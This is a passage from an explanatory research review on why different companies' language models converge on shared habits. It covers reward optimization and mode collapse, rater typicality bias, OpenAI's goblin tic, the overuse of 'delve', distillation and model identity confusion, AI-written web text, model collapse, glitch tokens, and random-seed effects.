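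*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The benefit of adding probability, $R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right)$, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

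$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO aims at the same solution.

For any two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\, e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to say "oak" or "maple", and the reward is 1.0 for "oak" and 0.9 for "maple". With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model should favor "oak" by 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.02$, the odds are 148 to 1, so "oak" appears more than 99% of the time even though its reward is only slightly higher.

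GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training goal itself causes this narrowing, even when the training software works correctly. With a weak penalty, such as a $\beta$ of 0.001, the model that best meets this goal has effectively one answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing more specifically to maximizing the average reward, which is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring answer. The penalty only counteracts this effect.

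Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If the starting model favors one correct answer over another by 9 to 1 and both earn the same reward, the odds stay at 9 to 1 whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore gave good but rare answers a reward bonus that offsets their low starting probability. This made answers more varied without lowering their quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

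The formula describes the result of perfect training, but developers usually stop well before that point. It also explains only why a model narrows its answers. Two companies' models will narrow to the same answer only if each model's starting probabilities and rewards together favor it.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

Human raters may supply a shared preference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favor text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to read seems truer. To put the bias into the formula, they split the reward into two main parts:

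$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The starting model's probability serves as the measure of familiarity, since pretraining teaches a model which text is common. Substituting this reward into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

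When several answers are equally useful, only the first factor differs between them. Training then raises the starting probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if three trees have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the exponent is 3, the cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most likely tree rises from 50% of answers to about 78%, which is close to the 81% share of "blue" in Parikh's Census.

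Now suppose a second developer's starting model gives the same trees probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. The two models initially agree on 37% of tries. If both developers' training applies an exponent of 3, the models agree on about 56% of tries, and with an exponent of 10 they agree on 92%, even though neither developer copied anything from the other.

Sharpening can also make models agree less. If the second model's probabilities are 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, its favorite tree differs from the first model's, and an exponent of 10 reduces agreement from 36.5% to about 24%. Sharpening could therefore produce both the shared "oak" and models' different favorites when they choose a number from 1 to 100.

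### How strong the evidence for typicality bias is

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and measured how predictable each answer was to two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 and 0.65. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its predictability relative to the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

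Two equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, so some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. The HelpSteer result supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

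Zhang and colleagues also examined four more preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They describe this as a human bias, but GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and another dataset mixed several kinds of label. The test didn't control for whether the answers were correct.

If typicality bias were the only cause, training would never change which answer is most likely, because raising probabilities to a power preserves their order. But in Ansari's tests, most models' most frequent choice of a number from 1 to 30 changed after tuning, although the different prompts may explain some of the changes. Developers also usually start reward training from an instruction-tuned model, which may already rank answers differently from the base model. The bias would then sharpen a combination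 of the two models' probabilities.

The size of some collapses is also hard to explain by typicality bias. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that models asked to choose evenly gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the top option's score was more than 14 units above its rival's, or odds of over a million to one. If the starting model favored that option by 2 to 1, typicality bias would need an exponent of about 20 to produce such a gap. The paper instead attributes the collapse to post-training for instruction following. This fits the checkpoint measurements, in which one-word answers narrowed mostly before preference tuning.

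*Verbalized Sampling* is named after its remedy, which is to ask a model for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a joke about cars, the model gave the same one five times: the car got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road. The new request produced five different jokes. Across creative-writing tasks, it made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The model can therefore still produce other answers after training, but this would be true whatever caused the narrowing, so the remedy's success provides little evidence about typicality bias.

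### The goblins in ChatGPT

A developer has traced one odd habit to the reward responsible. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

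Employees and users noticed a larger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and whose instructions asked for playful language, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

The instructions explained part of this, but mentions of goblins were becoming more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

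OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It investigated further and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

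OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI also instructed Codex never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

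This is much better evidence than outsiders can usually get, because OpenAI could inspect the rewards and training data directly. But OpenAI didn't report a training run that changed only the reward, and its account doesn't show how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from reusing the model's answers.

Druck's comparison showed that the goblins also stayed within one model family. The case shows that a reward can accidentally create a quirk, but a quirk shared between companies would require their rewards to favor the same thing or their models to learn from one another's text.

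### Whether human raters explain "delve"

Unlike the goblins, the overuse of "delve" and similar words appears in at least two model families. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, collected 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. They then had the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The post-trained version used 28 of the 32 words more often. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4.

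A popular explanation for why language models overuse words like "delve" is that the words come from the raters' own English. Technology companies often hire raters in Africa and Asia, and in 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that "delve" is more common in varieties such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for "delve" and related words in the International Corpus of English, which samples English from many countries, and didn't find them especially common in any variety.

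This leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't refute it. Most of the samples contain only about a million words, and "delve" appeared just 0.58 times per million even in scientific abstracts from 2020, so samples that small could easily miss a real difference.

Juzek and Ward also tested whether raters prefer such words regardless of dialect. In the 2024 study, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote pairs of abstracts, one with at least three of 21 typical chatbot words and one with none. After exclusions, people in India gave 607 ratings of these pairs and showed no clear preference overall. When the abstract with chatbot words had "delve" in its first sentence, raters chose the other one about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with chatbots. They also think forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may have made those abstracts worse.

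The 2025 study used Llama to write many versions of each abstract, then selected pairs of similar length with the largest difference in the number of words that Llama overuses. It excluded any version that used "delve" or another well-known chatbot word. Participants came from countries in the Global South, 90% of them from Africa. In 4,039 ratings, they chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

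A preference that small could matter. Reward models usually assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096. The optimal policy would multiply the odds in favor of the wordier abstract by 2.6 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about 120 if $\beta$ is 0.02.

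The 52.4% is less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but they report only that its average differs from zero, not from the 50% of an even split. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could produce. The preference also seemed to reverse, to 46.6%, in pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced".

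Neither study shows that raters prefer "delve" itself. A new experiment may not settle the question, because people's reactions to the word have changed. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that a little over a year after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common in unscripted science and technology podcasts than it would otherwise have been. Its use later fell below the expected level as the word became known as a sign of chatbot writing. Raters today may find it familiar or suspicious for reasons that didn't exist when OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT.

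Juzek and Ward suggest that raters might also favor these words because people skimming unfamiliar text in a hurry may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Age is another possible reason, since raters tend to be young and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Either explanation could apply to several companies at once, but neither study tested them.

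### Whether reward models and model judges prefer common answers

Developers also use models to judge answers, and these judges prefer familiar text, such as their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared model and human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

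To find out why, the researchers measured each answer's perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. They couldn't do this for GPT-4, but most of the open models they tested favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of these judges, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. A judge could therefore favor another company's text because it resembles what the judge would have written.

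These models are old, and familiarity only partly explains the preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a model compare answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. The judge still favored English over Chinese when perplexity was equal. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes other research in which judges favored models from their own family or models that behave like them.

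Reward models have a related weakness. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared them with scores from six leading reward models and four model judges. The scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like about equally, which would lead training to favor one of them for no good reason.

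Some of the weaker match is unavoidable, because correlations tend to fall when answers are similar in quality. The result also doesn't show that reward models favor the most common answer. Their preferences could be arbitrary, in which case different companies' reward models might favor different answers.

Most reward models also can't represent disagreement, because they give each answer a single score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) proposes a model that produces a range of scores instead. In one example, the new model's scores formed several separate groups, while a conventional reward model gave the same score every time.

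### What companies are known to share

Companies could end up with similar rewards by using the same raters, datasets or judges. Several use the contractor Mercor, but different people may rate answers for each company, and they may follow different instructions. Juzek and Ward point out that companies keep most details of this work secret, including who the raters are.

Public preference data is a clearer way for models to end up with the same habits, because any developer can download it. Nvidia's HelpSteer contains human ratings. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings, so a developer who trains on it teaches its model to write the kind of answer GPT-4 rated highly, even if the model never trains on text GPT-4 wrote. If several developers do this, their models could come to share the habits GPT-4 rated highly. Outsiders don't know which of these datasets, if any, the developers of the largest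 commercial models used. Even when the data are public, as with OLMo 3's lighthouse stories, finding a habit in the preferred answers doesn't show that preference tuning rewarded it.

A more direct test would be to have reward models from several developers score short answers that people consider equally good, such as "oak" and "larch". If all the reward models scored "oak" higher, rewards could explain why different companies' language models choose the same tree. If the reward models favored different trees, the shared choice would have to come mainly from the language models' starting probabilities.

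## How habits spread when models learn from other models' text

A model can pick up habits from another company's model by training on text that model wrote. Along with the facts, the student model learns names and phrases the teacher often uses. Anyone with access to the text could see these habits in it, unlike in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait.

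Developers may get other models' text by deliberately collecting answers from a rival's model, using a public dataset that someone built with a chatbot, or crawling web pages that people wrote with AI.

### Deliberate distillation

A developer that deliberately distills a rival's model usually wants to copy its skill at coding or reasoning, but the answers used for training also reflect that model's style.

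In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs. According to Fortune (2026), it alleged that they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so the company had political as well as commercial reasons to publicize it. Even if the allegation is correct, it doesn't show which habits, if any, the developers' models picked up from Claude.

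*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment on whether a model can pick up another model's identity from text that never mentions it. Researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several models and removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company. They then fine-tuned the OLMo 3 32B base model on each set of answers and asked it who it was. It called itself Claude 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on answers written by people. GPT-4o's answers had a smaller effect, raising the rate at which the model called itself GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

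The training examples contained no names, so the model must have learned from its pretraining text that an assistant that writes this way is called Claude. After training on GPT-4o's answers, eight of nine base models called themselves GPT significantly more often. The exception was Pythia, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT.

To separate style from content, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" language without formatting. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the effect's original 66 percentage points remained, so that model also responded to the content. Each result comes from a single training run and only 22 questions about identity, but the main differences are too large for that to matter much.

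A model trained on Claude's answers can adopt Claude's name without adopting its opinions. After such training, a Qwen model called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, but it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while Claude and GPT-4o hedged.

### Public datasets and Dr. Elena Rodriguez

A public dataset written by a chatbot can give several developers' models the same habit, even if none of the developers used that chatbot. The clearest demonstration is *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026), which recovered Elena Rodriguez, an expert Claude often invents, from other companies' models.

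The models came from an earlier project on false beliefs. Its researchers had Claude write five collections of documents, each containing false facts about a different subject, and fine-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on them. Brzozowski and colleagues wanted to discover what such a model had learned without looking at its training data. They gave each model an almost empty opening, such as "The" or "In", and left out the usual chat format. For every possible next token $x$, they then compared the probabilities before and after fine-tuning:

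$$s(x) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{after}}(x) - \beta \log p_{\text{before}}(x)$$

The researchers sampled each next token using scores that exaggerate what fine-tuning changed, instead of the fine-tuned model's own probabilities. The setting $\beta$ controls how strong the exaggeration is. They used $\beta = 1$, which gives each token a weight of $p_{\text{after}}^2 / p_{\text{before}}$, where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the token's probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

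Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "Elena" from 0.1% to 2%, while "the" stays at 10%. The fine-tuned model would still produce "the" five times as often. Under the new scores, "Elena" has a weight of 0.02² / 0.001, or 0.4, and "the" has a weight of 0.1² / 0.1, or 0.1, so "Elena" becomes four times as likely as "the". To keep out nonsense, the method excludes any token whose probability after fine-tuning is less than a tenth of the top token's.

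The resulting text repeated many of the false facts, often with exact numbers. Dr. Elena Rodriguez also appeared as an expert in all five subjects, as a baking scientist in one and a materials chemist in another. The table compares how often she appears in the training documents and in the recovered text.

| Subject of the documents | Training documents naming her | Recovered texts naming her |
|---|---|---|
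| Approval of a drug | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

In the first four subjects, the evidence covers every step of the copying. Claude reused a name, the name entered the documents, and models from Google, Meta and Alibaba learned it. The figure 47% also appeared in the recovered text for three unrelated subjects, and the words "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking" appeared in all five.

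The result for cake baking is unexplained. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a different version of Claude may have added the name when it rewrote the documents, but they could not check this. The method exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning by design, so the percentages don't show how often these models would name Rodriguez in ordinary use. Each model was also trained on a narrow collection, and a name would presumably have a weaker effect in a large commercial dataset.

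### AI-written pages on the web

Web pages can spread a habit without any developer choosing to train on a chatbot's text. Brzozowski and Chung found that a once-genuine Spanish-language website about volcanoes now lists Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, two names that Claude often generates, as its experts. Any company that crawls the site may train its next base model on those names.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. They ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the programs' errors, partly by using pages from before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

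AI text is more common on new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* also found 35% among pages in a July 2026 crawl that had publication dates after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages have such a date, and they may not be typical.

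Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* gives a much lower figure, 10%, for all English-language pages that month. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text and corrected for AI text that the detectors missed, which may explain part of the gap between 10% and 24%.

These figures describe the web, but developers filter what they collect. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones, so a developer that favors prominent sites would take in less of it. Some AI text still gets through. OLMo 3's public pretraining data contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT, and the 32B base model called itself GPT in 25.6% of replies before any instruction tuning.

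### Models that give another model's name

Many finished models also misidentify themselves, which *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls a form of identity confusion. *Some models don't identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models and found that more than a third gave another model's name at least once when asked general questions such as "What is your name?" DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%.

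A model's claim to be another company's assistant is weak evidence of distillation, though people often treat it as proof. In the fine-tuning experiment, training OLMo 3 on answers written only by people raised the rate at which it called itself GPT from 25.6% to 45.5%. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. Chinese web text about those assistants is a simpler explanation than Anthropic having distilled both.

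The wording of the question also matters. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used indirect questions, such as which company a film detective would accuse of building the model. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano almost never did. Such questions invite a model to guess or play a role. Krishna and Jain also call their results correlational.

A correct name doesn't rule out copying either, because developers can train a model to state its name. Kimi's rate in the same test fell from 61% to 11% between versions K2.5 and K2.6, and Qwen's fell from 74% to 14% between 3.5-Plus and 3.6-Plus. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* reports another test, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 tries on July 17 and in none of 40 three days later. This suggests that Moonshot had changed how it served the model.

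### Inferring who trained on whom

Other researchers have tried to detect copying by measuring how similar two models' answers are. Krishna and Jain describe a 2025 method by Lee and colleagues, who combined answer similarity with questions about identity and concluded that many widely used models showed high degrees of distillation.

Similarity alone can't establish that one model learned from another. Cosine similarity, for example, is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model learned from the other. It will also be high if both models learned from a third or from the same human writing. The classifier that assigned most of Grok's answers to GPT-4o has the same limitation.

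*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* reports how seven models changed when told they were Claude. In scenarios that rewarded lying, the real Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its replies, and GPT-5.2 never did. When told it was Claude, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 used such phrases in 42% of its replies, up from 12%. It also said "I appreciate" in 61% of replies and used em dashes in 93%, compared with 1% and 0% for Sonnet. GLM had therefore learned a caricature of Claude, which could have come from Claude's answers or from web text.

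Kimi K3 used the Claude-like phrases in 11% of replies whether or not the researchers told it that it was Claude. Like Claude, it almost never lied in these scenarios, but neither did GPT-5.2. Neither its honesty nor its style shows that it learned from Claude in particular. The researchers chose the phrases by hand, so they may have missed other similarities.

### What repeated training does to rare answers

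If AI text makes up a growing share of the web, each generation of models learns partly from the previous one. Researchers call the resulting decline in quality "model collapse". Rare answers are especially likely to be lost.

Suppose that a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and that its successor trains only on $n$ answers drawn from it. An answer with probability $p$ is missing from all of them with probability

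$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model learns from 1,000 of its predecessor's answers, an answer that the predecessor gives once in a thousand tries has a 37% chance of disappearing, while an answer it gives a tenth of the time is practically certain to survive. Once an answer disappears, no later model can learn it from its predecessor. Real networks lose answers more slowly, because they assign some probability even to text they have never seen.

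Adding human text can bring back answers that models have stopped giving. If half of each new 1,000-example training set is fresh human writing, and people give a rare answer once in a thousand tries, the 500 human examples in each round have a 39% chance of including that answer at least once.

Chatbots also favor common answers, which speeds up the loss. Suppose 70% of people compare time to a river and 30% to a thief, and that post-training squares a base model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If $x_t$ is the base model's probability for "river" in round $t$, and people write a share $h$ of the next round's training text, then

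$$x_{t+1} = 0.7h + (1-h)\frac{x_t^2}{x_t^2 + (1-x_t)^2}$$

With no human text, "river" rises from 70% to 84%, 97% and 99.9% over three rounds. If half the text is human, "river" levels off at 83%. If three-quarters is human, roughly the share of pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate contain no AI text, it levels off at 75%. Mixing in human text therefore limits the narrowing rather than just delaying it, as long as people don't pick up the models' habits in their own writing.

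This example doesn't show whether different companies' models would become more alike. Models that train only on their own output would lose rare answers at random, so each might lose different ones, but models that train on the same web would tend to lose the same ones. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages resembled one another 33% more than other pages did, but they consider it an open question whether model collapse occurs when the text comes from many different models.

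### Which shared habits copying can explain

Some habits appeared before models were trained on other models' text on a large scale. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving the same few answers before ChatGPT existed, and people already favored the number 7 in the 1970s. Copying may have strengthened such habits, but it isn't needed to explain their origin.

The habit of claiming to be ChatGPT must come from text written after ChatGPT's release. Copying is a plausible source of stock phrases such as "testament to", but nobody has traced that phrase from one model's output into another model's training data.

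The name Elara is a stronger candidate for a habit learned from other models' text. In OLMo 3's public data, it is much more common in the post-training stories, most of which trace back to ChatGPT conversations, than in the pretraining fiction. Chatbot text is therefore a likely source of the name, but copying alone can't explain why OLMo uses it so much more often than those stories do.

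## What tokenizers, architecture and random seeds contribute

Nearly every model compared so far is a transformer, a network in which the calculation for each token can draw directly on all the earlier tokens. The habits these models share could come from that design or from similar training text, and comparing transformers with one another can't separate the two causes.

However, design alone can't explain habits that first appear in post-training, because a base model and its tuned version have the same network design and practically the same tokenizer. In Ansari's tests, Qwen3-1.7B favored 17 before tuning and 15 afterward, and only tuned models avoided round numbers. When the language changes, the same models also favor words with different meanings. Design and tokenizer could still affect how readily a network learns a habit from its data.

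### How a tokenizer splits text

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this thousands of times. If "t" and "h" often appear together, they become "th", and a later merge may turn "th" and "e" into "the". The finished tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to any new text.

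These tokenizers usually attach a space to the word or number that follows it, so "17" at the start of a reply and " 17" in the middle of a sentence are separate entries in the vocabulary. Each has its own embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the token, and the model has to learn from its training text that both mean the same number. Which form a model is more likely to produce depends on where the prompt ends. Ansari points out that a researcher who measured only one form would get a plausible but wrong probability for the number.

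It is still unclear whether the way a tokenizer splits names or numbers affects which ones a model favors.

### Glitch tokens

Tokenizers cause one well-understood quirk. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a smaller sample of text before they train the model. If a string is common in that sample but almost absent from the training text, it gets a token whose embedding the model never properly learns. The embedding may stay near its small starting value or shrink toward zero. When someone asks the model to repeat the string, the embedding gives it almost no information about the text. Researchers call these glitch tokens, and the most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

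*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes models that respond to under-trained tokens with invented or garbled text, or get stuck repeating themselves. In GPT-4o, the character 頃 appears to trigger the token that ends a reply, and a user could mistake the sudden stop for evasion.

To find glitch tokens, Land and Bartolo looked for unusual embeddings and then prompted each model to repeat the suspect tokens. They counted a token as confirmed if the probability the model gave it stayed below 1%. In most models, confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. In OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, the embedding measures correlated closely with how often each token appeared in training.

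Three models that share a tokenizer show how much the training text matters. GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia 6.7B trained on the text collection used to build their tokenizer, and they had 10 and 14 confirmed glitch tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo v1.7 used the same tokenizer but trained on different text, and it had 178 confirmed glitch tokens.

Developers who reuse a tokenizer can therefore end up with the same glitch tokens. Stability AI's StableLM2 slightly modifies the tokenizer that OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 extend it. Land and Bartolo found " ForCanBeConverted" among the glitch tokens of all three. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o also failed on many of the glitch tokens that these three models share. Conversely, some tokens that caused trouble in Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer.

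Some glitch tokens come from a single document. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, to one file that repeats placeholder Latin to show how long a variable name can be in Java.

The best evidence that the token itself causes the failure comes from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a model described "fort awesome" as an icon library but "fortawesome", a single glitch token, as a game about building forts. The researchers replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell exactly the same text, and left the model's weights unchanged. Across ten models, this fixed an average of 85% of the glitch tokens.

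Tang and colleagues used a broader definition than Land and Bartolo. A token failed if the model couldn't correctly repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed. Some of these failures may reflect a general weakness at spelling and counting rather than a lack of training on that token. The tokenizer doesn't fully determine which tokens fail. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have the same vocabulary, but 17.2% of it failed in the smaller model and 12.4% in the larger one.

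Glitch tokens can't explain why models overuse words such as "oak" or "serendipity", because glitch tokens are strings that models struggle to produce.

### The same text in three designs

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained three architectures on the same text: the transformer used for the Pythia models; Mamba, a state-space model; and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at each token.

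The researchers trained each of the three designs six times, using a different random seed each time. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. All 18 models used the same tokenizer, and for each seed the three designs received the same passages in the same order.

Michaelov and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the models gave to words in ordinary sentences with some much simpler predictors. One was the n-gram probability, which depends only on the previous $n-1$ words, written here as $h$:

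$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{c(h\,w)}{c(h)}$$

$c$ is the number of times a sequence appears in the training text. If "the edge of the" appears 1,000 times and "forest" follows it 80 times, "forest" has a 5-gram probability of 8%. When $n$ is 1, the probability is the word's overall frequency.

All three designs went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to match overall word frequencies, then depended less on those frequencies and more on five-word sequences, and then changed more slowly. From training step 80 of 4,000 onward, the log-probabilities of any two of the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their designs differed.

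These results suggest that the text and the training task matter more than the model's design. The phases also appeared in transformers of very different sizes and in models trained on a second text collection. Michaelov and colleagues therefore attribute them mainly to the task of predicting the next word. The particular word frequencies the models learned must come from the text, though, because the task can't determine which words are common.

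The researchers measured the probability of the word that actually came next in each sentence, not the model's top choice, so a correlation of 0.93 doesn't mean that the models would choose the same tree. The probabilities can also correlate strongly just because all the models have learned that "the" is more common than "lighthouse". The 18 models had only 130 to 169 million weights each, were trained on about 2 billion tokens, and had no post-training.

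The experiment also didn't test any of the quirks. A more direct test would be to give all three designs the same post-training, then ask them to name a tree and pick a random number. The One-Word Census can't replace this test because Parikh did not compare its models by architecture.

Land and Bartolo report that Jamba, a hybrid of the transformer and Mamba architectures, often gave the token it was repeating a probability unusually close to 1. They suggest that the architecture may be responsible, but this is only one model, and its tokenizer and training data also differ from those of the other models.

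### What changes with the random seed

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied how much models diverge when only the seed differs. They compared five training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, by measuring the KL divergence between the runs' next-token probabilities. The average divergence over many contexts went through four phases during training.

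| Phase | Training steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | All runs spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | The runs learn the same word frequencies and become much more alike |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | The runs start to use context, but in different ways |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | The runs slowly become more alike again, at least in the larger models |

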